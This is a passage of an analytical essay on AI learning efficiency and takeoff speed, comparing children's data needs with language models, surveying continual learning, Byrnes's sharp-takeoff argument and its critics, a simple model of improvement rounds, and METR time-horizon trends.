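The usual reply is that most of what a child sees is redundant. A kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next, and much the same from day to day. Ordinary video compression takes advantage of this. At one megabit a second, enough for a watchable picture, 16,000 hours of video come to about 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. Text compresses too, but only to perhaps a quarter of its size, which would leave the model with 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes. On those assumptions, the child and the model have received about the same amount of data.

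LeCun replies that a learner needs some redundancy. If each moment were unrelated to the last, there would be nothing to learn. A baby learns that dropped cups fall by seeing it happen repeatedly. But the ten-thousandth hour in the same kitchen probably teaches much less than the tenth, so the raw number of bytes overstates how much the child has to learn from.

Children who are born blind usually learn to talk at close to the normal age, and they grow up to reason as well as anyone else. They have touch and hearing, but these senses carry far less data than sight. Turing made much the same point about teaching a machine, using Helen Keller as his example. Sight is therefore very unlikely to be the main reason children need so few words, although it may well explain why they are better than some models at following a line.

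It is also unclear what we could learn from a total number of bytes, because different data teach different things. A learner could watch any amount of kitchen video without learning the date of the French Revolution, or read an entire encyclopedia without learning to catch a ball.

### Is evolution a kind of pretraining?

Another explanation for the gap is that children inherit some of their learning from evolution. Babies do not behave like Turing's blank notebook. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which infants of three or four months already expected a hidden object to go on existing. Some psychologists think babies are born with systems for keeping track of objects, space and numbers. If so, the 50 million words are only the last stage of a child's training, which began with hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

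*AI Learning Efficiency* argues that people are more likely to inherit an ability to learn than a store of information about language. Children can't inherit the words of any language, because a baby can learn whichever language is spoken around it. The human genome also has little room for stored knowledge. It holds about 700 megabytes, which also have to describe the rest of the body. Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion weights, needs about 12 gigabytes of memory, 17 times as much as the genome holds.

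The point about words is convincing, but the one about storage is weaker, because a small amount of information can replace a large amount of experience. MIRI's coin-tossing learner, which started as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, could have started with 720,000 heads and 260,000 tails instead. Those two numbers fit into about 40 bits but replace 980,000 throws. Similarly, a genome might hold a short instruction, such as to pay attention to faces or to expect solid things to stay solid, that a network would need millions of pictures to learn.

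Evolution probably explains part of the gap between AI systems and children, especially in seeing and moving, where our ancestors faced the same problems for a very long time. It might also explain some of the gap in grammar. It can't explain how children learn thousands of particular words, or how students learn organic chemistry, because those details could not have been in their genes.

Whether the comparison is fair to the models matters less for a forecast about AI than one might expect, because developers can't copy what evolution built into children. Nobody knows how to read it out of the genome or the brain. Until someone does, or finds something that works as well, developers have to make up for it with more data. But because children have this head start, the 50 million words a child needs don't show how few an AI would need without it.

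### Learning within a prompt

A trained model can also learn from its prompt, the text and pictures it receives before it answers. If you explain the rules of a card game you have just invented, the model can usually play it, although its weights don't change. Learning from a prompt may be a fairer comparison with a person learning something new, because both the model and the person draw on what they learned earlier.

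In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, compares self-driving cars with teenagers learning to drive. Teenagers learn in a few months of irregular practice, and some can drive passably after ten or twenty hours, while self-driving cars took many years. The group blames AI's poor data efficiency, but sees no reason why AI should always learn less efficiently than people. It also sees no reason to think that the human level is the limit, particularly since people differ so much in how quickly they learn.

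But those twenty hours follow about sixteen years in which the teenager has learned to judge distances and guess what other people are about to do. We should either compare the twenty hours with only the last stage of the machine's training, such as teaching an already capable system the layout of a new city, or include the teenager's childhood and compare the total with all of the machine's training. Much of the disagreement about how slowly AI learns comes from mixing these two ways of counting.

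Models seem to learn best from a prompt when the new task combines things they can already do. In the KiVA experiments, Yiu and colleagues put two solved examples in the prompt before each puzzle, but the models did no better than without them. Those models were weak at the visual skill itself, and two examples weren't enough to teach it. Astra did well on the games in ARC-AGI-3, even though it had to learn them entirely from what happened while it played.

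The length of a prompt is also limited. K3 accepts up to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A child who hears 50 million words in five years hears that many in about four weeks. A prompt of that length has plenty of room for the manual of a new machine, but not for the years of experience that people gain in a profession. Developers can help by having the model take notes and look them up later.

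The right comparison depends on what is being forecast. The time needed to produce the first capable system depends on all of its pretraining, so the trillions of tokens count, although parallel hardware shortens the time they take. For a trained system starting a new job, the relevant measure is how much it can learn from a few documents and corrections. A current model can learn from these, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless someone has saved it. Making such learning last is the problem of continual learning.

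## Would an AI that learns mainly from experience start out as weak as a child?

Today's language models start out strong because they learn from text that adults wrote. A system that learned mainly by trying things and seeing what happened would lack that head start, so it might begin like an infant. Some leading researchers think developers will need such systems to get well beyond human ability. The childhood argument may apply better to these systems than to any current model.

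### Learning from consequences

The usual method for learning by trial and error is reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a reward (a number measuring how well it did), and adjusts its network so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. AlphaZero learned chess this way, with a reward for winning.

David Silver led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In their 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that an AI can become competent at many tasks by imitating people, but probably can't become superhuman at many of the important ones that way. They say developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. They also point out that human data doesn't include discoveries people haven't made yet, such as new theorems.

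Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want to extend this method to ordinary life. Their AI would keep learning for months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. Its rewards would come from the results of its actions, not from an expert's opinion of its plan. For example, if people bake its cake recipes and report how they taste, the AI can discover a good recipe that an expert who only read it would have underrated.

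But someone has to bake the cake before the AI can learn from the result, so the soufflé problem applies here too. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug still needs trials, which take time, and suggest that such delays may put a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. The delays would slow progress considerably in medicine but hardly at all in mathematics.

Their proposal doesn't require an AI to start out weak. AlphaProof learned from human proofs first, and they hope to combine learning from experience with the breadth that present models get from human data. An AI could go through pretraining and then spend years learning from its own actions. It would begin those years as capable as a current language model.

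Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). The company takes a more radical approach, using no pretraining and no human data, according to its investor Sequoia Capital's announcement, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Its learner therefore starts with less than a newborn has.

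Even if such an AI started out weak, customers might never use it in that state. AlphaZero started with random moves and was superhuman within hours. The difficulty is finding a practice environment as good as a chessboard. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a talk in which Sutton showed a video of an infant crawling around and examining his toys, to illustrate how people create new knowledge from experience. The infant's toys obey the laws of physics without anyone having to program them. An AI would need either a robot, which learns in real time, or a simulation accurate enough that what it learns there also holds in the real world.

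### Models that don't get better at their job

Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce it. He rated them five out of ten at jobs such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips, which he thought was impressive, but they didn't improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

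A model can improve during a session. When Patel writes an essay with one, the first few paragraphs it suggests are bad, so he rewrites them and shows it the result. Its suggestions then get better, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next session.

Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. In Patel's analogy, nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become.

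Having the model write its own notes helps, but notes leave things out. Patel used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which condenses a long session into a summary. Afterwards, it would often undo an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

A company can instead change the model's weights as it works, by training it further on records of that work. But an editor makes only a few remarks a day, which is very little data for a neural network, and intensive training on a few new examples can damage skills the network already has.

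In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the gap is smaller than it looks. He thinks people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Current AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each result, but they are improving at both. He suspects that a little extra training would solve Patel's podcast problems, and that companies haven't made such training easy for customers. He thinks that in programming, confusion and trouble working independently hold models back more than a failure to learn does.

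A forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, says the change might come gradually, with developers giving a model extra training every week, and later every day, on more and more data from real work. The forecaster sees a 50% chance that AI will learn on the job as flexibly as people do by the end of 2028, mainly because AI programmers would by then be speeding up the research. Patel gives the same odds by 2032. His test is whether an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience after six months as well as a human editor would.

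By December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he predicted that it would be real progress but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He compared it to learning within a prompt, which GPT-3 could do in 2020 and developers are still improving.

The same essay, reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), describes companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. This leaves out a likely middle case, in which models learn on the job but so slowly that practising beforehand still saves a lot of time. Airlines, for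 example, train pilots in simulators even though pilots also learn on the job.

Some of the progress in 2026 has been in memory within a single task. For example, OpenAI's memory features helped GPT-6 Astra get a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. But these features don't change the model's weights, and six months of video editing would produce far more to remember than a game does.

It is also unclear whether developers can add continual learning to a language model. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suspected that the remaining obstacles were practical and economic. Another cited an argument that reinforcement learning can't turn a model trained to imitate into a continual learner, and that a continual learner has to train that way from the start. If that argument is right, developers may have to give up some of the advantages of pretraining, which would make a weak start more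 likely.

### The gifted 15-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, came closer than Patel to describing a young AI. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said the first superintelligence might resemble a brilliant 15-year-old, eager to work but without very much knowledge. Its makers would release it to become a programmer or a doctor, and it would then learn by trial and error.

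Sutskever thinks the term "general AI" has misled people into expecting a finished mind that can already do every job. By that standard, he says, humans aren't general intelligences either, since they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He conceives of superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do every job.

He believes such a learner is possible because people learn mathematics and programming so well. Evolution can't have prepared them for either, so he concludes that they must have a better method of learning. Part of that method may be an inner sense of how well they are doing. A teenager learning to drive can tell that she is driving badly without waiting for an examiner.

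Sutskever's student fits the childhood argument in that it starts out ignorant and needs experience, but it learns quickly, and many copies can learn at once. Patel thought that if copies did different jobs throughout the economy and then merged what they had learned, the resulting model could do every job. It would in effect be superintelligent, he thought, even if no AI ever redesigned itself.

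This is plausible because 100,000 copies, each working for a year, would collect as much experience as 2,500 people do in 40-year careers. No human has ever worked in even a hundred professions, let alone thousands.

Merging the copies' experience would be harder than collecting it. The simplest way is to gather records from every copy, train one network on them, and replace all the copies with the result. Copies could instead train separately and average the changes to their weights, but averaging can destroy lessons. If one copy's training raises a weight by 0.02 and another's lowers it by 0.02, the average change is zero. Some lessons also conflict. For example, one editor may like short sentences and another long ones, so the merged system has to learn when to follow each preference. A law firm also might not allow its confidential work to train an AI that serves its rivals.

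Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but said it was hard to know how rapid, because the world is big and much of it changes at its own pace. Some countries might also restrict the use of such an AI, and he expected faster growth in countries with friendlier rules. He thought any sensible plan would include a gradual release. Patel expected plenty of warning. Competing companies release new methods quickly, so he thought the public would see a broken early version of continual learning before a good one.

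### A weak start followed by a sharp takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, doesn't expect that warning. In 2025 he argued that an AI could be weak for a long time and then become superintelligent very quickly. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Language models will never be able to run large projects by themselves, such as founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue. A different kind of AI will.
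2. That AI will learn in roughly the way a human brain does. Byrnes thinks human intelligence comes mostly from a fairly simple learning method in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Our small genome has room to describe it, and the brain that evolved on the savannah could also invent farming and rockets.
3. A brain-like learner doesn't get adult abilities by imitating text. Like AlphaZero, it has to work its way up from nothing. Until its designers have found nearly all the pieces, it does nothing useful that a language model can't do better, so few people pay attention.
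4. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also have stopped it from doing impressive work in the first place. Once it does impressive work, the hard problems are therefore almost over. Its designers can enlarge it, run it faster, copy it and merge what the copies learn.
5. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might therefore take only 0 to 30 person-years of research.

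Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of research in two years, about the longest Byrnes expects this stage to last. At the shortest, a single training run might produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence within the same week. He says the forecast in *AI 2027* requires millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap.

The takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. He expects recalcitrance, the denominator in Bostrom's fraction, to be so low that ordinary human effort is enough. An AI that does research could shorten the process further, but he thinks the crucial part would be over by then.

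Byrnes also thinks that training an AI from random numbers to the level of a human adult would take perhaps a couple of weeks, because a machine could learn over 100 times as fast as a person by thinking faster, learning in parallel and wasting less time. Fitting a 20-year upbringing into two weeks would require learning about 520 times as fast, and it would leave almost no room for experience that has to happen in real time.

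He expects the training to need very little hardware. He guesses it would take a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Ten H100s, common data-centre chips that each perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would need about 23 days, so his estimates of time and hardware roughly agree. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could run the finished AI at human speed, and could even train it in many months.

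These figures assume that the brain's method takes little computing power. Spread over 20 years, 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations is about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> a second, a thirtieth of Davidson's estimate for the brain and millions of times lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's. One reader objected that the brain has about 100 trillion connections. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of more than 4,000 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Byrnes would answer that an AI needn't store a number for every connection, but he admits that his estimate rests largely on his own opinions about what the brain computes.

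Like Sutskever, Byrnes doesn't expect the new superintelligence to know everything. It might be unable to answer a question about cryptocurrency, for example. But after a day of reading and trying out programs, which for it would be months or years of study, it would understand the subject better than any human expert. So a test might show that the AI didn't know something dangerous, but the AI could learn it by the next day.

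Much of Byrnes's case depends on the claim that language models will fall short, and he says outright that he isn't arguing for that claim. If they keep improving until they can do most AI research, much of the takeoff will have happened before his brain-like learner arrives.

### Why the rise might be smoother

The critic who replied to Byrnes in the most detail argues that a new method would first appear in a weaker form. Its inventors would have only part of the brain's method, or a wasteful version of it, and would make up for this with more computing power. Someone with a large data centre would probably use the method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The critic expects the takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance that it takes about a decade.

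Developers could also combine the new method with language models. Even a brain-like learner could presumably gain something from the enormous record of human work, so it might become useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. People would then notice it gradually improving on existing products.

Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks him what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat it whenever the subject came up would probably get in the way of her learning. He does think that predicting what Bob would say helps Alice. The critic replies that it doesn't matter whether this is called imitation. If predicting what people do makes a learner better, developers can give an AI far more human data than any child gets, and its progress through the human range should be smoother.

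This seems a good reply, since the learner doesn't have to use human data the way a language model does. But Silver's company is deliberately avoiding human data, so at least one well-funded group believes that using it as a shortcut has drawbacks.

Both sides cite the game of Go. One version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours of training. That looks like Byrnes's sharp rise. But the field as a whole took many years to cross the human range, using programs that drew on human games and advice.

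The critic estimates how much more computing an AI needs to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play, measuring the gap in standard deviations of human players' skill. In Go the gap is about 5.5 standard deviations, and he estimates that closing it takes 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, he expects each tenfold increase in computing to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans, so the same gap would require nearly 40,000 times as much. A developer who could reach the skilled level with a few chips might manage a 30-fold increase within weeks, but a 40,000-fold increase would take a very large data centre.

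Another reader argues that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's method consists of, say, 20 separate inventions, an AI with only some of them should already be useful, though it might be very expensive to run or only about as capable as an unskilled worker. Someone else replies that engineers may not find the pieces in the order that evolution did. If you take apart a steam engine and copy it piece by piece, the copy may not work until you add the last piece, even though the engine's inventors improved it gradually from cruder machines.

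The steam engine example shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that one is likely. As the first reader pointed out, Byrnes still needs to explain why most of the work would come before the first impressive results.

Such a valuable method also raises the question of why nobody has found it already. Byrnes grants that inventors rarely leave hugely profitable ideas undiscovered for long, but he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, was still unsolved despite a $1 million prize. Suitcases are weak evidence, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve them.

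A better explanation is that the necessary experiments used to cost too much. One participant in the discussion estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a lifetime, and that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 in 2030. Small groups have only recently been able to afford many experiments on that scale. If the estimate is right, the lack of a discovery so far is weaker evidence than it seems.

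Cheap computing also makes a good learner more dangerous. In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt uses the same estimate of the computing in a human lifetime and expects training runs of 10<sup>27</sup> operations soon, enough for more than 3,000 lifetimes. If an AI learned as efficiently as the best humans and needed no more computing than a brain, developers could make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. He expects the first good learners either to learn less from each experience than the best humans do or to need much more computing than a brain.

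### What would favour each side?

The smoother view would be more plausible if a clumsy form of continual learning earned money and improved over several years. The evidence would be stronger if the improvement came from combining new methods with language models, and if each step up required a much larger data centre. Developers and the public would then have years of practice with AI that learns on the job before any system did it better than people.

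Byrnes's view would gain support if language models stopped improving at long projects they do on their own, despite much more training. The evidence would be stronger if a small system that learned from little human data suddenly did something no language model could do, or if a brain-like learner went from the level of a small child to that of a capable adult in a few days of training, especially on only a few chips.

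Ineffable Intelligence could provide an early test, since its learner starts from nothing. Slow progress that depended on ever more computing would support Byrnes's critics. But several years without impressive published results would be little evidence either way, because Byrnes expects a long period of poor results before the sharp rise.

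## Does a weak start make a takeoff slow?

Suppose the first general AI starts out like a child and takes ten years to reach adult ability. Bostrom and many other forecasters use "takeoff" for the period that begins at roughly human level, so those ten years would come before the takeoff and delay it. Whether the takeoff would also be slower depends on what happens after the AI reaches adult ability.

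### Rounds of improvement

Imagine that AI improves in rounds. In each round, AI systems and the people working with them make a new system that is twice as good at AI research. The first round takes time t, and every later round takes a fraction q of the time of the round before it. As long as q is less than 1, the rounds add up to:

t + tq + tq² + tq³ + … = t ÷ (1 − q)

If the first round takes two years and q is 0.5, the next rounds take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the total is four years. If the first round takes six months instead, the total is one year. If q is 1, the AI keeps doubling its ability, but every round takes as long as the first. If q is above 1, each round takes longer than the one before.

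| q | Ten rounds, first takes 2 years | Ten rounds, first takes 6 months | Total for endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 years | 1 year | 4 years or 1 year |
| 0.9 | 13 years | 3.3 years | 20 years or 5 years |
| 1 | 20 years | 5 years | No limit |
| 1.1 | 32 years | 8 years | No limit |

Nobody could fit endless rounds into four years, because a round would eventually have to take less time than a chip needs for a single calculation. But the later rounds add little to the total time. When q is 0.5, the first three take three and a half of the four years.

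A long childhood could delay an AI's takeoff without slowing it. An AI switched on in 2030 might reach human level in 2040 and finish its takeoff four years later, in 2044. If it had grown up in a month, the takeoff would still have lasted four years, but it would have run from 2030 to 2034.

Counting from when the AI was switched on would give fourteen years in the first case, so some of the disagreement is about when to start counting. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, Tyler doubts that there is a natural starting point, because he expects what improves itself to be a company full of people and machines. He asks whether, if Google builds the AI, we should count from Google's founding.

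### What a weak start can change

A low starting level affects when the rounds begin. It might also affect t, if an AI that learns slowly at first still learns slowly when it starts doing research. It is less clear why a low starting level would affect q.

Suppose each round makes research a times as fast, and the next improvement takes d times as much research as the last one. Then:

q = d ÷ a

If research becomes twice as fast and the next improvement takes one and a half times as much work, the next round takes 0.75 times as long as the last (q = 0.75), and the rounds get shorter. If the next improvement takes three times as much work, q is 1.5 and they get longer. There is no obvious reason for the speedup or the increase in work to depend on what the AI was like ten years earlier.

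Childhood would matter much more if every new system had to go through it again. Say the first round of research takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, but each new system also needs three months of training that nobody can shorten. Over ten rounds, the research takes about a year and the training takes two and a half years. Cegłowski's doubt about moving a mind into a new design matters most in this case. If developers can carry most of the learning over, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 program, they avoid most of those two and a half years.

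The AI's level could also decide q directly. Hall points out that chimpanzees will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. He suspects that the average human mind may be just below the level at which a mind can improve itself without limit, and asks whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off. (He puts the IQ a research scientist needs at about 140.)

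On this view, speed alone doesn't help much. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, a machine of the same price would run that AI 1,000 times as fast as a person thinks. The AI could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. But if it never had an original idea, it would only learn what others already knew.

This is a good reason to think a weak AI won't start a takeoff. It gives much less reason to expect a slow takeoff later, because human engineers can keep improving the AI until it passes whatever level is needed. An AI could spend twenty years with q above 1 and then cross a threshold that brings q down to 0.5. The threshold may also not be sharp, since even an AI without original ideas could write code and run experiments for the people who have them.

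### Why the rounds might not get shorter

Hall argued in another paper, *Engineering Utopia* (2008), that many stories of an overnight takeoff are circular because they assume an AI that is already superhuman when it starts to improve itself. This is a fair criticism of stories in which a program redesigns itself in one night, because an AI only as good as one ordinary programmer would make about as much progress in that time as the programmer would.

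In a passage that Tyler quotes, Hall also expected the early human-level machines to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers or computer scientists. Hall thought that an AI computer scientist, when one did arrive, would add only one more scientist to a field that already had plenty. Tyler answers that its owners could clone it. He also says that enthusiasts would count the years of what Hall calls "slow, inexperienced" machines as part of the time before takeoff.

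Tyler's answer about cloning is right if there are enough computers to run the clones. Hall's order of jobs has turned out mostly wrong, since language models were useful programmers while driverless trucks were still rare. That matters because programming is a large part of AI research, whereas an AI that could only drive a truck would do very little to improve the next AI.

Hall also argues that an AI would have to work to cover its own running costs, so it could spend only a small share of its effort on improving itself. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik was especially convinced by Hall's related point that an AI trying to become a world power by improving itself would have to outpace the whole world economy, and would do better to specialise and trade. These arguments make it unlikely that one machine working alone would get far ahead of everyone else. But they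 don't limit how fast the whole industry can progress, and Tyler notes that even a small share of a very large income would pay for a huge amount of research.

### 1,000 ideas at 12 hours each

The novelist William Hertling gives the most concrete reason for a long first round. He imagines a first AI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. To test each idea, it must train a new version for 10 hours, assess it for an hour, and spend another hour checking that nothing else has got worse. Testing the ideas one at a time would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. It can't test many at once, because each test needs another 10,000 computers.

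Hertling therefore rejects a hard takeoff, but he doesn't expect AI to stay weak for long. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needed 10,000 computers will need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. The world would then contain a civilization of such AIs, all thinking faster than people. He compares this to chess, where the best program is on so many machines that computers can play far more top-level chess than all the strong human players together.

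The tests also get shorter under Hertling's own assumption about hardware. If the owners keep spending the same amount on computers, the 12,000 hours shrink to about five days after ten years and a little over an hour after twenty, even if the AI never gets any better at choosing what to test. So the figure of 1.4 years is a value for t, and we can infer little about q from it.

The 1.4 years may also be too long, because developers usually test ideas on small networks before using them in large ones. But a full training run of a leading model now takes weeks or months, so testing every idea at full size would take far longer than Hertling estimated.

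Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, takes the argument about testing further. He assumes that intelligence helps a researcher choose the right experiment but doesn't make the experiment run any faster. Let b be the chance that the researcher spots the best idea available. Otherwise the researcher picks at random from a pool in which a share r of the ideas would work. The chance that the next test succeeds is:

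b + (1 − b)r

If a tenth of the ideas would work, a brilliant researcher with b = 0.9 has a 91% chance of success and an ordinary one with b = 0.1 has a 19% chance, so the brilliant one progresses about five times as fast. If hardly any would work, the advantage rises to nearly nine times, which is the upper limit. In Luuk's simulations, a researcher who always chose correctly still needed about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

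The limit of nine times comes from Luuk's definition of intelligence. His researcher can choose between experiments but can't invent a quicker one, which is something good scientists do. Still, he is surely right that some tests have a minimum length. If no round could take less than three months, the ten rounds that took four years in the table would take five and a quarter years.

Luuk grants that trial and error can be much faster when everything happens on a computer. A lot of AI research is done this way, though training a large model takes time too.

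### Does each improvement make the next one harder?

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Dvorsky and Naam disagree about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Naam, a science fiction author, believes that people can build a machine smarter than themselves, but not that it would then rapidly become far smarter still. He says that being twice as smart as a human doesn't mean you can make yourself infinitely smart. For many computing problems, exponentially more computing power yields only roughly steady progress. Drug development has become harder in a similar way, so each new drug costs more than the last.

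In terms of the formula, Naam thinks d is large. If every improvement took twice as much research as the one before, AI would have to double the speed of research with each improvement just to keep q at 1.

His examples show that this can happen, but not that it happens in AI. Researchers rarely need perfect solutions to those very hard computing problems, and finding a good approximation often takes little computation. New drugs also have to be tested on people.

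Tomasik has a different reason to expect AI research to get harder. He points out in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that engineers are currently improving systems far less intelligent than themselves. Once AI reaches the engineers' level, it will have to improve something as smart as itself, with nothing smarter to copy. He compares this AI to a company that has caught up with the market leader and can no longer learn from the leader's products.

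He describes the usual argument for an explosion with two equations. While people do the work, the intelligence of AI, I, grows by a constant amount c each year. Once AI does the work, it grows in proportion to itself:

dI/dt = c, and later dI/dt = kI

The second equation gives exponential growth, which eventually overtakes any linear growth. But Tomasik warns that this could take a long time. Suppose two AIs both start at a level of 1. People add 1 to the first every year, while the second improves itself by 10% a year. The second takes 39 years to overtake the first.

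He also doubts that intelligence must grow at a rate proportional to its current level. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who notes that computers made engineers much more productive for decades, but chips didn't improve any faster because they became harder to design.

Tomasik thinks the best arguments for a rapid takeoff are about speed and copying. If a human-level AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, it might do the work of 10,000 engineers. But Hanson argues that faster minds would raise output once, after which it would grow at the old rate. In the round model, such a speedup would greatly shorten t but not change q. If q is 1, cutting t from two years to a day would still allow ten doublings in ten days, so a takeoff could be hard even if it never accelerated.

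### From child to genius

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, debated takeoff speed with Robin Hanson online in 2008. Yudkowsky argues that people think of a village idiot and Einstein as far apart because they normally compare people only with each other. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he says, the two are almost at the same point, since their brains have nearly the same design. The distance from a child to a genius would also be small on this scale.

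Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a mouse scores 0, a child 95 and a genius 100, and that AI gains five points a year. It would take 19 years to reach the child's level and one more to reach the genius's. The AI's progress would never speed up, but people watching for signs of human intelligence would see very little for 19 years and then a great deal in the twentieth.

The example works only if AI improves at a steady pace on the right scale, and nobody knows how to measure that scale. Chimps and children differ in many ways, and a language model's abilities don't match those of any single age, so it can't be placed at one point between them.

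The history of computer Go offers some evidence. People began writing Go programs in the 1960s, and for decades even the best lost to keen amateurs. In 2008, the program MoGo beat a professional who had given it a head start of nine stones, a very large handicap. In 2013, Crazy Stone beat a professional with a head start of only four. AlphaGo beat the European champion without any handicap in October 2015, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's greatest players.

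Go shows that a long period of weakness is a poor guide to how much longer the rest of the climb will take. After forty years of weak programs, a forecast of another forty before a champion lost would have been badly wrong. The step from European champion to the very top took only five months. Earlier steps within the human range took much longer, with decades between beginner and good amateur, and seven years between the nine-stone win and the European champion. Progress also sped up when DeepMind brought a new method and many more chips to the problem, so Go can't show that the last part of the climb is always short.

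Bostrom suggested that an AI's abilities might jump suddenly if it passed a threshold in reading and then took in the whole internet. Tomasik replies in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay that an AI that could read like a six-year-old would probably come before one that could read like a ten-year-old, and that the earlier AI's makers would already have given it the internet.

Developers have already trained language models on large parts of the web, at a time when the models could barely write a sensible page. No future AI will therefore gain much by being the first to train on it, although a better learner might learn more from the same text.

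### How fast have weak systems improved?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task a system can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimates then rose to 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 200-fold increase from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 in less than three years, or one doubling about every four and a half months.

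The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, and METR gives a range of 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few remained that could show its limit.

The horizon is also much shorter if we require a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%.

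On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version of the test with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

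GPT-4's weakness at long tasks in 2023 didn't mean that progress would be slow. Within four years, the best systems went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of a week. But the trend shows little acceleration. METR's earlier chart showed the horizon doubling about every four months. The change to 3.6 months is small and could easily come from the new tasks. If we count each doubling as a round, a constant doubling time means that q is 1.

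The horizon also mostly covers tasks that a computer can check. The new version adds some that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

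In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six recent models real tasks from her employer, Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI ability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Naam now bases his doubts on this sort of evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. Real work is messier than a test, and he thinks tests tend to use tidy tasks because those are easy to mark.

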